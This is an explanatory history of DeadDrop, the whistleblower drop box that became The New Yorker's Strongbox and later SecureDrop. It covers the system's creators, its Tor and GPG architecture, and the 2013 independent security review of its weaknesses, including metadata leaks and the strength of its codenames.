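# The origins of SecureDrop: DeadDrop and The New Yorker's Strongbox

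## Why DeadDrop was written, and who made it

DeadDrop was open-source software that let anonymous sources send documents to journalists and exchange messages with them. Aaron Swartz, an American programmer and activist, wrote the code. Kevin Poulsen, an editor at the technology magazine *Wired*, had the idea and managed the project, and James Dolan, a computer-security specialist, designed the protected environment around the code. *The New Yorker* opened the first installation in May 2013 under the name Strongbox, four months after Swartz's death. Freedom of the Press Foundation, an American nonprofit that supports journalists, took over DeadDrop that October and renamed it SecureDrop. The foundation has said that more than 70 organizations use it.

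### Phone records, WikiLeaks and the newsroom

Journalists had long protected confidential sources by refusing to name them, in court if necessary. Phone and e-mail records made that refusal much less effective, because they show who contacted whom and when. E-mail providers often hold the text of messages as well. Investigators can demand these records from the phone or e-mail company without the newsroom knowing. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Guide to SecureDrop* (2016), a report from Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, a prosecutor who can identify the source from digital traces does not need the reporter's testimony.

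Freedom of the Press Foundation's *What Is SecureDrop?*, part of the software's documentation, traces many recent American leak investigations to material the authorities secretly obtained from phone and e-mail companies. The foundation wrote in May 2013 that the Obama administration had prosecuted more whistleblowers under the Espionage Act than all earlier administrations combined. MIT Center for Civic Media's *HOPE X*, notes from a 2014 conference talk about SecureDrop, lists Thomas Drake, Shamai Leibowitz, Stephen Kim, Jeffrey Sterling, John Kiriakou and Chelsea Manning among the people prosecuted.

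Two days before Strongbox opened, the Associated Press disclosed that the Justice Department had secretly obtained two months of call records for about twenty of the AP's phone lines. TechNewsWorld's *New Yorker Launches Strongbox Source-Protection Service* reported that the department was apparently trying to find out who had told the AP about a foiled plot to blow up a passenger jet. The seizure came too late to have prompted DeadDrop, but it shows the danger to sources well.

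WikiLeaks, Julian Assange's organization for publishing secret documents, had meanwhile offered sources a way to submit material online. Poulsen knew the subject from his own reporting. According to the *About the Author* page for his book *Kingpin*, he and a co-writer broke the news in June 2010 that the government had secretly arrested an Army intelligence analyst. The analyst was Manning, whom the government suspected of leaking hundreds of thousands of documents to WikiLeaks.

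By 2012 WikiLeaks had closed its submission system and faced a staff revolt, according to the Tow Center's *A Brief History of the SecureDrop Project*, a chapter of the same guide. Former staff members started a rival, OpenLeaks, which never gained a comparable following. *The Wall Street Journal* and Al Jazeera had also set up drop boxes soon after WikiLeaks, but these faltered over technical and privacy problems, as Freedom of the Press Foundation recalled when Strongbox opened.

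Poulsen told the Tow Center that it bothered him that *Wired* had "no dedicated channel for people to communicate with us securely." He said WikiLeaks had once had a usable system, and if WikiLeaks could manage it, journalists should be able to as well. But James Ball, who had worked at WikiLeaks, wrote on the day of the launch that *The New Yorker* had delivered what WikiLeaks "only ever pretended to have," as quoted in OpenNews' *The New Yorker Launches Strongbox*.

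Boing Boing (2015) reported that Lisa Rein, who interviewed Poulsen for a documentary about the software, also said WikiLeaks had inspired the idea. There is no further evidence of a connection. Jacob Appelbaum, a WikiLeaks volunteer, said in a 2015 speech that Swartz had assisted WikiLeaks. Rein looked for evidence of this during her research but found none, according to a later note on *Wish Chelsea Manning a Happy 28th Birthday!* (2015), a page by the organizers of Aaron Swartz Day, a yearly event in Swartz's memory.

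WikiLeaks was an outside organization that received documents and stood between the source and the press. Poulsen instead wanted the drop box inside the newsroom. According to Techdirt's *Aaron Swartz's Last Project* (2013), which relays Poulsen's account of the work, the publisher had to physically control the system and keep it on equipment separate from the rest of its network.

SecureDrop's documentation explains the legal reason for having each newsroom own its server. If an outside company ran one server for several newsrooms, a court could order that company to hand over data and the newsrooms might never know. When the newsroom owns the server, the order has to go to the newsroom, whose lawyers can contest it first. A publisher can still lose in court, so the system also had to leave the publisher with as little as possible that could identify a source.

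### Tor, GPG and metadata

DeadDrop relied on existing tools for that second job. Tor is a network that passes internet traffic through a series of computers called relays. No single relay can link the traffic's origin to its destination, because only the first has the origin and only the last has the destination. A website can also run inside the network as an onion service, usually called a "hidden service" in 2013. Its address ends in .onion, and people can reach it only through Tor. A source who visits such a site does not reveal a network address to the newsroom, and someone watching the source's connection sees only that the source is using Tor.

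GPG is free encryption software that uses a pair of keys. Anyone may have the public key, which locks a file, but only the matching private key can unlock it. A newsroom can therefore keep its public key on the server that receives documents and its private key somewhere else. A thief or police officer who takes the server then can't unlock the files using only what is stored on it.

Neither Tor nor GPG removes metadata, the information stored with a file, such as the author's name, the device that made it, or the time and place of a photograph. Tor hides the route a document took and GPG hides its contents in transit, but the journalist who decrypts the document also gets its metadata, which can identify the source.

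The project was named after the dead drop, an espionage technique in which one person leaves an item in an agreed hiding place and another collects it later, so the two never meet. *DeadDrop/StrongBox Security Assessment* (Czeskis, Mah and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a message slipped into an inconspicuous library book.

### Who did what

Swartz was an obvious person to ask because he already knew the technology and had shown that he would work for a public cause. He had helped write the RSS standard for web feeds at fourteen, and later worked on the Creative Commons licenses and Reddit. Techdirt reports that Poulsen had in mind the energy that Swartz, a young start-up founder, had put into the argument over copyright terms, and his part in creating Tor2web, a service that lets people open onion services in an ordinary browser. Swartz agreed on condition that the code would be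 open source, free for anyone to use, when the system launched.

The two men worked on it in their spare time and met in person to work on it only once, at *Wired*'s offices in San Francisco, according to the Tow Center. According to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *History and credits*, Swartz developed the web application that sources and journalists use, Dolan was the architect of the "hardening guide and security environment," and Poulsen managed the project.

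Hardening a computer means closing off whatever an attacker might exploit, such as services it does not need. This mattered for DeadDrop because a sound web application gives little protection on a badly configured server. DeadDrop therefore came as a package, and Dice's *A Last Aaron Swartz Project Sees the Light of Day* lists its contents as the code, installation scripts, setup instructions and a hardened version of Ubuntu, a free operating system.

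Dolan began by persuading three colleagues from the security industry to meet Swartz and review the design and, later, the code, according to the tribute that Freedom of the Press Foundation published after Dolan's death. He also wrote a step-by-step security guide for organizations installing the software. It was so detailed that Swartz wrote in an e-mail that Dolan went "a little overboard," though perhaps that was not a bad thing.

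Poulsen's job was largely to get corporate approval for the project. While Swartz wrote the code, Poulsen looked for servers and bandwidth at Condé Nast, which publishes both *Wired* and *The New Yorker*. According to Techdirt, executives had questions and the lawyers had more. Poulsen had served a prison sentence for computer hacking before becoming a journalist.

Accounts differ on who deserves credit for the project. Marketplace's *Aaron Swartz's 'Strongbox' could help protect sources* (2013) says Poulsen created Strongbox with Swartz's help, and wrongly calls Poulsen a *New Yorker* reporter. Three months later, Czeskis and colleagues name Swartz alone as the initial designer and developer. International Business Times' *Strongbox* credits Poulsen and Swartz jointly and leaves out Dolan. One Freedom of the Press Foundation page says Swartz coded the system "with assistance from" Poulsen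 and Dolan, while the foundation's tribute to Dolan calls him a co-creator.

Distinguishing who had the idea from who wrote the code resolves most of this disagreement. In a 2014 talk that Aaron Swartz Day transcribed, Poulsen said he "recruited Aaron to do the project." This fits the Tow Center's finding that Poulsen devised DeadDrop and everyone's agreement that Swartz programmed it. It is less clear how much of the design was Poulsen's. His author page says that he and Swartz worked together to "design and develop" the software, but no account credits him with any particular part of the code.

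Dolan was left out because he was a very private man who, the foundation wrote, constantly insisted that Swartz deserved all the credit. But the longer credit, with three names, is fairer, because by the time the foundation took over, Dolan was the only person who fully understood how to install and run the system. The foundation hired him for that reason.

### When they did it

The foundation dates Swartz's work to 2011 on its *History and credits* page but to 2012 in *What Is SecureDrop?*, where the sentence is otherwise the same. The tribute to Dolan also dates the prototype to 2012, and the Tow Center dates even the project's conception to that year.

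The idea for DeadDrop, at least, must be earlier. Czeskis and colleagues noted that DeadDrop had joined GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, on November 11, 2011. That date shows only that someone had opened an account by then, not how much code existed, but people usually have the idea for a project before they register it.

Reports from the launch agree with the GitHub date. OpenNews wrote in May 2013 that the plans had started nearly two years before, which would mean the summer of 2011, and TechNewsWorld, citing Poulsen, reported that DeadDrop had taken close to two years to build. Both reports probably rely on the same account by Poulsen, so they count as one piece of evidence, separate from the GitHub date.

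The completion date is less uncertain. The Tow Center says the first version was finished in December 2012, and Techdirt says the code was stable by that month. The most likely sequence is that Poulsen approached Swartz around the middle of 2011, the project was on GitHub by November of that year, and much of the joint work, including Dolan's, took place in 2012. If so, each of the foundation's dates is correct for part of the work.

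An earlier start also rules out Assange's self-imposed exile as a reason for starting the project. The Tow Center counts the exile among WikiLeaks' troubles when the project began, but Assange entered Ecuador's embassy in London only in June 2012.

### Swartz's death and the rights in the code

Swartz probably wrote all of DeadDrop while there was a criminal case against him. Police had arrested him in January 2011 over downloads of academic articles from JSTOR, a subscription archive, and federal prosecutors later charged him with wire fraud and computer fraud, as Poynter (2013) reported. He allegedly downloaded about four million articles, and he faced a possible long prison term. The case had nothing to do with DeadDrop, which the foundation calls "an unrelated side project."

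Swartz killed himself on January 11, 2013, at the age of 26. The code was stable by then, and a rough launch date had been chosen. After his death, the launch felt less urgent to the people around him, and there was the question of who now owned the software. An open-source license has to come from the copyright holder, and Swartz had agreed to release the code openly at launch but died before then.

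Swartz had left all his intellectual property to Sean Palmer in his will, and Palmer gave the project his blessing. Poulsen also wanted to know whether Swartz's family and closest friends would approve of going ahead, and Alec Resnick, Swartz's friend and executor, reported that they did. Techdirt reports both approvals in its account of what Poulsen wrote.

Poulsen then helped move the project from *Wired* to *The New Yorker*, which had a long record of investigative reporting. The code came out at launch under the GNU Affero General Public License, which met the condition Swartz had set. The license lets anyone use and modify the software, and requires those who run a modified version as an online service to offer their users the modified code.

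## How a document travelled from source to journalist

The code released in May 2013 was part of a larger system of computers, USB drives and passwords. Czeskis and colleagues, security researchers from academia and industry, downloaded the code and its documentation on June 4, about three weeks after the launch, and set up a copy to test. Their assessment describes the route a document took at that time.

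### The threat model

A threat model lists what a system has to protect and which attackers it has to withstand. DeadDrop's main purpose was to keep the source's identity secret. It also had to keep messages and documents private and unaltered, and keep the site online and usable.

Czeskis and colleagues describe two main kinds of attacker. The first can watch or alter internet traffic, and could be an internet provider, an investigator with wiretap powers or someone snooping on a café's Wi-Fi. The second can get at the servers themselves, and could be an untrustworthy employee, a burglar, the police or whoever ended up with a computer the newsroom had thrown away.

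The design offered no protection if an attacker had already compromised the source's computer. A program that recorded keystrokes or took screenshots would capture everything before Tor or GPG could encrypt it. Help Net Security's *The New Yorker launches anonymous dead-drop tool* quotes the magazine's similar warning to sources that, if their computer is compromised, they should consider anything they do through Strongbox compromised as well. An employee therefore couldn't safely use a monitored office computer and first had to get the documents out of the office, a step DeadDrop couldn't hide.

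DeadDrop relied on the security of Tor and other software, so an attacker who altered Tor's code could defeat it. It also could not protect a source whose employer had marked a document to show whose copy had leaked. These gaps were hard to avoid because a newsroom can secure its own machines but not a source's laptop or workplace.

### The machines

Sources and journalists used separate websites, each a Python program running on its own server. The source website ran as a Tor hidden service. Both servers were meant to be behind the company's firewall, which blocks unwanted connections from outside, with an exception for the hidden service. The servers exchanged files through sshfs, a tool that lets one computer use folders on another over an encrypted connection.

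Help Net Security, citing DeadDrop's documentation, reported that the second server stored the messages and documents and a third monitored the security of the other two. The monitoring server had no part in moving documents. SecureDrop later used two servers, one for the site and its files and one for monitoring, according to the Tor Project's *Tor at the Heart*.

Journalists reached their website through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection into a private network from outside it. The installation guide also called for an offline computer to issue digital certificates, including those journalists used to prove their identity.

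The last machine was the secure viewing station, where journalists decrypted and read what had arrived. It never connected to a network. It had no hard drive where a file might stay behind, and instead started from a CD that contained a complete operating system.

Nearly all this equipment was on the newsroom's side. The source needed only Tor Browser, a free web browser that connects through Tor. Columbia Journalism Review's guide describes the same imbalance in SecureDrop and says it is deliberate, because the source is usually in far more danger than the reporter.

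### Sending a document

The source started at an ordinary page on the news organization's website, which explained how to get Tor Browser and gave the .onion address. At that address, the source received four random words to memorize. One set the reviewers got was "hoorahs weltering emulous televising." The next page had a form for writing messages and uploading files.

The words may have come from a crossword dictionary. Swartz's *Deaddrop*, a copy of the early code, includes the license for the UK Advanced Cryptics Dictionary, but there is nothing in the notice about what the dictionary was for. Digital Trends' *Why Strongbox matters* attributes the odd vocabulary to Swartz's sense of humor.

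This four-word codename served as both username and password. It let the source deal with a newsroom "without revealing her real identity or resorting to e-mail," according to DeadDrop's description, which Vice quoted. Anyone who found the codename written down could open the source's mailbox, read the journalist's replies and write in the source's name. The paper would also be evidence that its owner had used the system. But the codename didn't unlock documents the source had already sent.

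A wiretap on the source's connection would show when someone there used Tor and roughly how much data they sent, but not the .onion address or the document. A subpoena to the source's internet provider could produce at most the same information, and only if the provider had kept it. A wiretap at the newsroom would show Tor traffic but not where it came from. An agency that could watch both ends had a better chance of linking the two, because it could try to match a large upload at one end with data arriving at the other at the same moment. Czeskis and colleagues thought DeadDrop would probably fail against an opponent that could monitor traffic on that scale.

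When the file reached the server, DeadDrop encrypted it with the newsroom's GPG public key before writing it to disk, so anyone who stole the servers would get only encrypted files. According to the documentation, the web server kept no access logs, which normally list visits to a site. Dice reported that *The New Yorker* also promised not to record a visitor's network address, browser or operating system. The reviewers pointed out that the documentation didn't mention other records, such as error logs, and that an attacker who got into the machine could read any that existed.

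A subpoena could expose more than a theft of the server, because the newsroom had the private key and a court could order it to decrypt documents as well as hand over the server. Anonymity would still protect the source, as Nicholas Thompson, the editor of *The New Yorker*'s website, explained in WNYC Studios' *Meet Strongbox*: "if we don't know, nobody can make us tell them." This protection held only if the document itself didn't identify the source, and DeadDrop left the document's metadata in place.

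### Reading it

Journalists had to visit the journalist interface to see whether anything new had arrived. They downloaded the encrypted file, copied it to a USB drive and carried it to the viewing station. There they plugged in a second USB drive, which held the private key, and decrypted the file. After reading it, they had to destroy the decrypted copy and erase the encrypted one from the first drive. International Business Times and Digital Trends describe much the same routine at *The New Yorker*, with one laptop for downloading files and another computer for opening them.

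A thief who stole the first drive would have only an encrypted file. The second drive was more valuable because it held the key, but the thief would also need the key's passphrase and a file to decrypt. Only two journalists had access to the key and knew the passphrase. This limited the number of people who could lose the key or give it away, but the newsroom might be unable to read anything if both journalists were unavailable. The viewing station would be of little use to a thief once the journalist had switched it off and removed the drives.

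A wiretap on the VPN would reveal the network addresses at both ends, though not the documents. If the newsroom had put its servers in another building, the police could use those addresses to work out which building to search. Czeskis and colleagues therefore wanted journalists to connect through a Tor hidden service.

The offline viewing station also protected the newsroom from the documents, since anyone could send a file to DeadDrop, including someone who wanted to break into the newsroom's computers. *Designing the next generation of SecureDrop* (Myers, 2025), a talk by a developer at Freedom of the Press Foundation, gives the example of a PDF that secretly reports back when opened. It can't do this from a computer without a connection. The USB drives were the remaining route out, and the reviewers warned that a malicious file might use one to carry data or might erase the drive with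 the key.

According to the documentation, journalists who needed some of the text for an article were supposed to encrypt that part again on the viewing station, this time with their personal GPG key, before moving it to their everyday computer. This would keep the material safe if someone stole or hacked that computer, but the reviewers expected journalists to find the step difficult and to confuse the two keys.

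### Replies and the second codename

If a drop box works in only one direction, the journalist can't ask the source who wrote a document, whether pages are missing or what an abbreviation means. When the source is anonymous, the journalist also can't judge the document by who sent it. Thompson admitted that *The New Yorker* still had to verify that documents were real, and that not knowing the sender made this harder.

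DeadDrop gave each source a mailbox and created a separate pair of GPG keys for it. When a journalist typed a reply into the journalist interface, the software encrypted it with that source's public key and stored it on the server. The source could return to the .onion address at any time and enter the codename to open the mailbox and decrypt the reply. They could then answer or send more documents, and the journalist would know that these came from the same mailbox as before.

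The journalist never saw the source's codename. DeadDrop put the codename through a hash function, a calculation that always turns the same words into the same string of characters but is hard to reverse. It then used that string to generate a different set of words, which the journalist saw instead. According to the documentation, both sets had three words, but the code used four for the source's codename.

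The second name was necessary because the first was a password. If journalists had known the first, any of them could have opened the mailbox as the source, and so could anyone who hacked a journalist's computer or subpoenaed their notes. The second name only let journalists see which submissions belonged together. SecureDrop's later documentation adds that random names also prevent sources from choosing a username that reveals something about them.

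Replies in a source's mailbox were less secure than submitted documents. Someone who stole the servers could not open the documents, but could try to guess codenames until one opened a mailbox. The reviewers thought a rich attacker could do this. A reader's remark in LWN's *Comments on "DeadDrop and Strongbox"* (2013) suggests that DeadDrop added a secret when hashing codenames, which would make guessing harder for someone who had copied only the hashes. It would help much less against someone who took the whole server, because the secret was presumably stored there.

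Two-way contact also required more of the source than a single drop-off did, because they had to remember the codename and return to read a reply. DeadDrop couldn't notify them when a reply arrived, so they had to keep checking, and each visit was another chance for somebody to notice. The reviewers found no instructions for a source who forgot the codename.

The extra risk was probably worth taking for many leaks, because a newsroom may be unable to publish a document if it can't ask the source about it. A source who disagreed could choose not to return.

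### Why the server did the encrypting

Tor protected a document on its way to the server, and GPG protected it on the server's disk. In between, the server held a readable copy in memory. SecureDrop kept this arrangement, and Myers points out that it is not end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and the recipient can read a message.

An attacker who unplugged the server and took it away got only encrypted files, but one who broke in while it was running could read every new document as it arrived. The intruder could also collect codenames as sources typed them and use these to read the journalists' replies. Earlier submissions would remain encrypted because the private key was kept elsewhere, and Tor would still hide the sources' network addresses.

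Czeskis and colleagues described how a government might exploit this by seizing the server, ordering the newsroom to keep quiet, and continuing to run the site to catch sources. They knew of no such order but saw no reason one would be impossible. They also noticed a smaller weakness. Operating systems can move data to disk when memory runs short, which might leave a readable copy there, and the installation guide didn't mention turning this feature off.

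The reviewers preferred to encrypt the document on the source's computer with the newsroom's public key, so that the server would never have a readable copy. But the source would need software to do this, and each way of supplying it drew objections.

Websites use JavaScript to run programs in a visitor's browser. Myers says that SecureDrop asks sources to turn JavaScript off as a basic security principle. An attacker who controls the server can also replace any encryption program it supplies with one that doesn't encrypt. Zhu (2015), in slides about moving SecureDrop's encryption to the source's side, treated delivering code securely as a separate problem that also needed solving.

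Czeskis and colleagues suggested shipping the encryption program with Tor Browser or with Tails, an operating system that runs from a disc or USB drive and sends its traffic through Tor. This would take the program out of the server's control. Sources would also not have to install something made only for leaking, which could incriminate them if anyone searched their computer. But other projects would have to agree to include and maintain the program.

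Sources could use DeadDrop with an unmodified Tor Browser and didn't have to learn GPG, but they had to trust that nobody had taken over the newsroom's server. SecureDrop still worked this way in 2025, when Myers and others were designing an end-to-end encrypted replacement.

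## Strongbox at The New Yorker and the 2013 security review

*The New Yorker* opened Strongbox on May 15, 2013. Amy Davidson, a senior editor, promised sources only "a reasonable amount of anonymity," according to AFP's *New Yorker launches online anonymous tip system* (2013). She presented Strongbox as an extension of the mailing address that the magazine had printed in its first issue in 1925, according to WAN-IFRA, an association of news publishers.

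The Strongbox page carried a longer privacy promise, which the forum user vainrveenr (2013) copied in full in *More details of DeadDrop itself*. *The New Yorker* and Condé Nast would not put cookies in visitors' browsers or embed other companies' content. As Poulsen had intended, they kept the servers separate and under their own control, in a secure data center. They also warned that Strongbox "does not provide perfect security" and offered it "as is," at the user's own risk.

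The promise was too strong in describing the hidden service as offering "full end-to-end encryption" for communications with the magazine, because the server briefly held a readable copy of each document. The Independent's *Whistleblowing* went further and called Strongbox a "leak-proof leaking system" in its headline, although the article repeated Davidson's more modest wording.

### The Associated Press records

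The Justice Department told the Associated Press on May 10 that it had the news agency's phone records for April and May 2012, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. On May 13, the head of the Associated Press (2013) wrote to the Attorney General to protest "a massive and unprecedented intrusion" into its newsgathering. Strongbox opened on May 15.

The timing was a coincidence. Poynter reported that *The New Yorker* had planned to launch Strongbox in April but delayed it for technical tweaks, and Nicholas Thompson said the AP case hadn't prompted the launch, according to WAN-IFRA. One reader on LWN, a news site about free software, commented that nobody would have noticed Strongbox if it had opened on schedule.

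When WNYC Studios asked Thompson whether Strongbox would have protected the AP's source, he said that someone might still discover that a reporter and a source had been in touch, but that Strongbox would have made the transfer of information much more secure. That seems right. Strongbox could not hide calls the two had already made, so it would have helped most if the source had used it from the start.

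Poulsen had a better example in Chelsea Manning. In The Guardian's *Strongbox* (2013), he recalled Manning's statement to a military court that she had tried *The Washington Post*, *The New York Times* and *Politico* before turning to WikiLeaks, and had failed to get through to any of them. A drop box at one of those newsrooms would have given her a way to send the files. But her case also shows the limits of a drop box. Investigators caught her because she had confided in a former hacker, Adrian Lamo, in an online chat, not because of any weakness in how she sent the files.

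Thompson told The Guardian there was "an arms race between data capture and data privacy," and that data capture was winning. He told WNYC that people could also argue for changes in the law. When asked a few hours after the launch whether Strongbox had received anything, Thompson didn't know, but guessed "some combination of the Pentagon Papers and cartoon caption contest entries." The Pentagon Papers were a secret history of the Vietnam War, leaked in 1971.

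### First reactions

Programmers mostly liked Strongbox. According to OpenNews, it held the top three places on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, before lunch on launch day. In OpenNews' *Strongbox Reactions, Part II*, three people who worked on newsroom technology gave longer opinions. Mike Tigas, a developer at ProPublica, liked that the security code was simple and left encryption to GPG. Jonathan Stray, who taught journalists about security, thought Tor should protect sources even if *The New Yorker* mishandled the data. Jacob Harris, a software architect at *The New York Times*, considered Tor a clear improvement on earlier drop boxes that used ordinary encrypted web connections.

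The earlier drop boxes had set a low standard. Security analysts criticized *The Wall Street Journal*'s SafeHouse almost as soon as it opened in 2011. *The New York Times* considered building its own drop box that year but decided against it, according to The Guardian.

The doubts were mostly about how people would use Strongbox. Stray thought that technologists overestimate how many people can reliably install a program, and that a source who got stuck might send an e-mail instead. He knew of no usability testing. Harris pointed out that an employer might identify someone who uploaded files from work by looking for the computer that had just sent a large amount of data through Tor. For a really big leak, he would still have mailed an encrypted DVD from a random mailbox, with no return address.

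Stray also questioned how many stories needed Strongbox. The material had to be very sensitive, and a journalist had to be able to verify it without knowing who sent it and finish the reporting with little help from the source. Harris wasn't sure many such leakers existed, and suspected that most newspapers would gain more from handling ordinary tips better. Manning's approach to the *Times* had ended with a voicemail to its public editor that led to nothing.

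The programmer Jeff Larson wrote that DeadDrop would not be open source until its developers released the "puppet recipes," the scripts that set up the servers automatically. Outsiders had those scripts by early June and soon found that they didn't work.

### An outside review

Czeskis and seven co-authors dated their assessment August 11, 2013. The group, mostly from the University of Washington, included the security expert Bruce Schneier and the Tor developer Jacob Appelbaum. They reviewed the design, searched the code for vulnerabilities, followed the installation guide, and examined Strongbox as far as they could from outside. They assumed that Tor and GPG were secure and didn't test either.

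Czeskis and colleagues state that they did this audit free of charge and independently of the developers and of anyone using the system. They finished two months before Freedom of the Press Foundation announced SecureDrop. The Tow Center's history wrongly says that the foundation commissioned the audit after adopting the project, and hired the team. In its own announcement, as Techdirt quoted it, the foundation said only that the code had gone through an audit. Poulsen reviewed a draft of the assessment, but the team had no stake in the result.

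The reviewers got a working system after about 30 person-hours, although the same history describes them as spending thirty hours trying to install the software "before giving up." They did give up on the Puppet scripts, in which someone had disabled important sections that failed when switched back on. They fixed many of the other bugs and copied files into place by hand. The resulting system lacked the VPN, the monitoring server and some of the hardening.

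The installation guide caused much of the trouble. Its instructions included downloading packages onto machines that were never supposed to connect to a network. It also misspelled the names of folders and settings, and never described what the finished machines should look like, so the reviewers had to guess what the scripts were for. They concluded that an ordinary system administrator couldn't reasonably be expected to set up DeadDrop correctly.

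The reviewers suspected that *The New Yorker* hadn't fully run the scripts either, because the Strongbox server still revealed its web software version, which the scripts would have hidden. One setting is weak evidence about a whole installation, and Dolan, who had written the security guide, helped install Strongbox and may have hardened it in other ways. If the reviewers were right, though, even the person who knew the system best had not got the scripts to work properly.

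### What the code and the test files revealed

The reviewers found no conventional vulnerabilities in the application. They had looked for memory errors, weak ciphers, short keys, and ways to insert commands through its forms, among other things. This was a good result for a program that one person had written in his spare time.

The reviewers also submitted five copies of the Declaration of Independence to their own DeadDrop installation and checked what a journalist could learn about the sender from each file.

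| File | Author's name | Operating system | GPS location | Phone type | Date or time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smartphone photo | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| The photo saved as a PDF | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| The photo pasted into a Word document | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Web page saved as a PDF | yes | yes | no | not applicable | yes |
| Screenshot | no | yes | no | not applicable | no |

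All five files contained revealing metadata. Converting the photo to a PDF removed the location and the phone model but added the sender's operating system, while pasting the same photo into Word kept all the original metadata and added a name. A source would have had trouble predicting any of this. Five files are too few to show how often real leaks carry such data, and the reviewers admitted they didn't know what form real leaks took, but these were all ordinary ways to copy a document.

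Deleting metadata automatically could also have made it harder for a journalist to check that a document was real. Czeskis and colleagues therefore recommended that the software show the metadata to the source and let the source decide whether to delete it, preferably before the file left the source's computer.

The reviewers also had trouble with ordinary use. DeadDrop gave no reliable sign that an upload had finished, so they closed the browser too early and cut off their own large files. When they acted as journalists, they had to type GPG commands by hand, and the decrypted files had no extension to show their type. The journalist interface had no way to delete anything, and they missed important submissions among the junk. An attacker could disable a newsroom's drop box by flooding it with worthless files, because a journalist would have to carry each one to the viewing station and decrypt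 it.

Sources could also reach Strongbox without Tor. The reviewers did this through Tor2web, which Swartz had helped create, and a similar service. Someone watching such a connection can see which site the source is visiting, so the reviewers wanted DeadDrop to refuse these connections.

### How strong was a codename?

DeadDrop picked the words in its codenames from a list of about 129,000, so there were 129,000⁴, or roughly 2.8 × 10²⁰, possible four-word codenames. The strength of a random password is usually measured in bits, where a password of *n* bits is one of 2ⁿ equally likely possibilities. Each word added about 17 bits, since 2¹⁷ is 131,072, and four words gave about 68.

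Czeskis and colleagues thought this "far too little" against a strong attacker who had obtained the server's hard drive and could test guesses at full speed. They estimated that such an attacker could try every codename in 10 weeks for $2.5 million, using Bitcoin mining machines, which calculate huge numbers of hashes to earn new coins.

The arithmetic is sound. The reviewers assumed a machine that could calculate 50 billion hashes a second. Trying all 2.8 × 10²⁰ codenames in ten weeks would take a little over 900 of these machines, and the reviewers' budget would buy 1,000 at $2,500 each. Those 1,000 machines would finish in just over nine weeks, and on average the attacker would find a particular codename in half that time. A single search would cover every mailbox on the server, because the attacker could compare each guess with all the stored hashes at once.

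But those machines couldn't have done it, because a Bitcoin miner's chips only apply the SHA-256 hash function twice to a block of Bitcoin data and look for results below a certain value. They can't work through a list of words or compare the results with hashes from a stolen disk. DeadDrop probably also calculated its hashes differently, because it seems to have added a secret to each codename.

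An attacker would have needed general-purpose processors or specially made chips. One LWN reader, calculating the strength of a similar password, assumed a billion guesses a second. At that speed, one machine would take nearly 8,800 years to try all of DeadDrop's codenames. Finishing in ten weeks would take about 46,000 machines. A rich government could perhaps pay for that, or have its own chips made. So the reviewers' cost estimate was too low, but they were probably right that 68 bits wasn't enough against a state.

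The search would have given the attacker only the journalists' replies, not the sources' documents. Those replies could still harm a source, because a journalist's question might reveal what the source had sent or where the source worked. Harris had warned that leakers were most likely to get caught through conversation with a journalist.

The simple remedy was to use a deliberately slow hash function, such as scrypt or bcrypt. If each guess took 10,000 times as long, ten weeks of guessing would become about 1,900 years on the same hardware. A source logging in would hardly notice the delay.

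Czeskis and colleagues also wanted to remove the rarest words from the list, even though this would make codenames slightly easier to guess. Several of them together couldn't remember "baguios dipnoans sadhu stink" and had to write it down. The list also had 219 words with accented letters or other characters that were hard to type on an American keyboard, and about one source in 150 would get a codename containing one. Using more words from a shorter list would have made codenames easier to remember without making them much easier to guess. Another LWN reader's program, which used just over 2,000 common words, produced "disgust saucer cool library overall moral." Six words chosen at random from that list provide about 66 bits of entropy, almost as much as DeadDrop's four.

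The reviewers also warned that two sources might receive the same codename, which would let one read the other's replies. They had confirmed from the code that DeadDrop didn't prevent this, but a match was very unlikely. With 1,000 sources, the chance that any two would share a codename was about one in 550 trillion. With a million, it was about one in 550 million, and a newsroom would need around 20 billion sources for a 50% chance of a match.

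### Nine weeks without a reply

To find out whether anyone at *The New Yorker* was reading submissions, the reviewers sent documents to Strongbox and asked for an answer. The documents were designed to contact the reviewers' server if opened on a computer with an internet connection, which would have shown that staff were not using the offline viewing station. A media contact repeatedly told the Strongbox staff about the submissions and asked them to respond. The reviewers had still received no reply after more than nine weeks.

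The reviewers declined to speculate about whether the magazine had received the documents. The editors may not have looked, or may have seen no reason to answer an obvious test. The reply feature may also have failed. Stray had tried it briefly at the launch and couldn't tell whether it was working. According to Digital Trends' *What anonymous tipster tool Strongbox means for the future of online media* (2013), Dolan told readers that editors could "theoretically" communicate with sources.

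Whatever the reason, the silence would have been a serious problem for a real source, who would have kept checking the mailbox for two months, taking a small risk each time.

The reviewers also criticized the ordinary web page that introduced Strongbox. It didn't use HTTPS, which encrypts web connections, so someone who controlled the source's network could have replaced the .onion address with a fake one. They suggested including the instructions, hidden, in every page of the magazine's site so that nobody watching the traffic could tell who had read them. They also wanted the magazine to publish its version of the code and print a short fingerprint of each release in the paper edition, where a hacker couldn't change it.

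### The verdict

Czeskis and colleagues called the core application "technically decent" and DeadDrop as a whole a step forward, but concluded that it was not yet ready for non-experts to use against opponents with the resources of a state. Their concern was mostly with everything a newsroom and a source had to do around the program, rather than with the program itself.

They gave five main reasons for holding back: the errors in the installation guide, the metadata, the lack of advice to sources on staying anonymous, the lack of version numbers and the reliance on a VPN. Without version numbers, a newsroom could easily mistake an urgent security fix for a corrected typo.

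The VPN is the weakest of these reasons. The reviewers worried that it would reveal the servers' location, but *Anonymity of Leaking Servers* (2013), a message on a Tor mailing list, argued that Strongbox's server didn't need to be anonymous because everyone knew who ran it and could look up the magazine's network addresses. The reviewers also conceded that their alternative, a second hidden service, wouldn't fully conceal the servers.

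In a later blog post, *SecureDrop*, Schneier described the problems as "largely procedural." That fits the problems with the guide and the version numbers, but it understates the flaws in the software, which encrypted documents on the server, passed on their metadata and hashed codenames too quickly. Fixing those flaws took new code. Trevor Timm, the foundation's director, wrote for OpenNews that it based its first upgrades on the assessment.

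## How Freedom of the Press Foundation turned DeadDrop into SecureDrop

After Swartz's death, DeadDrop had no main programmer. The Tow Center calls the code "effectively abandoned," although Poulsen still managed the project. Somebody had opened GitHub tickets about the obscure words in the codenames and the fast hash function, but in August 2013 Czeskis and colleagues found that nobody had acted on them. Other newsrooms could download the software, but few could have installed it properly without Dolan.

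### The handover

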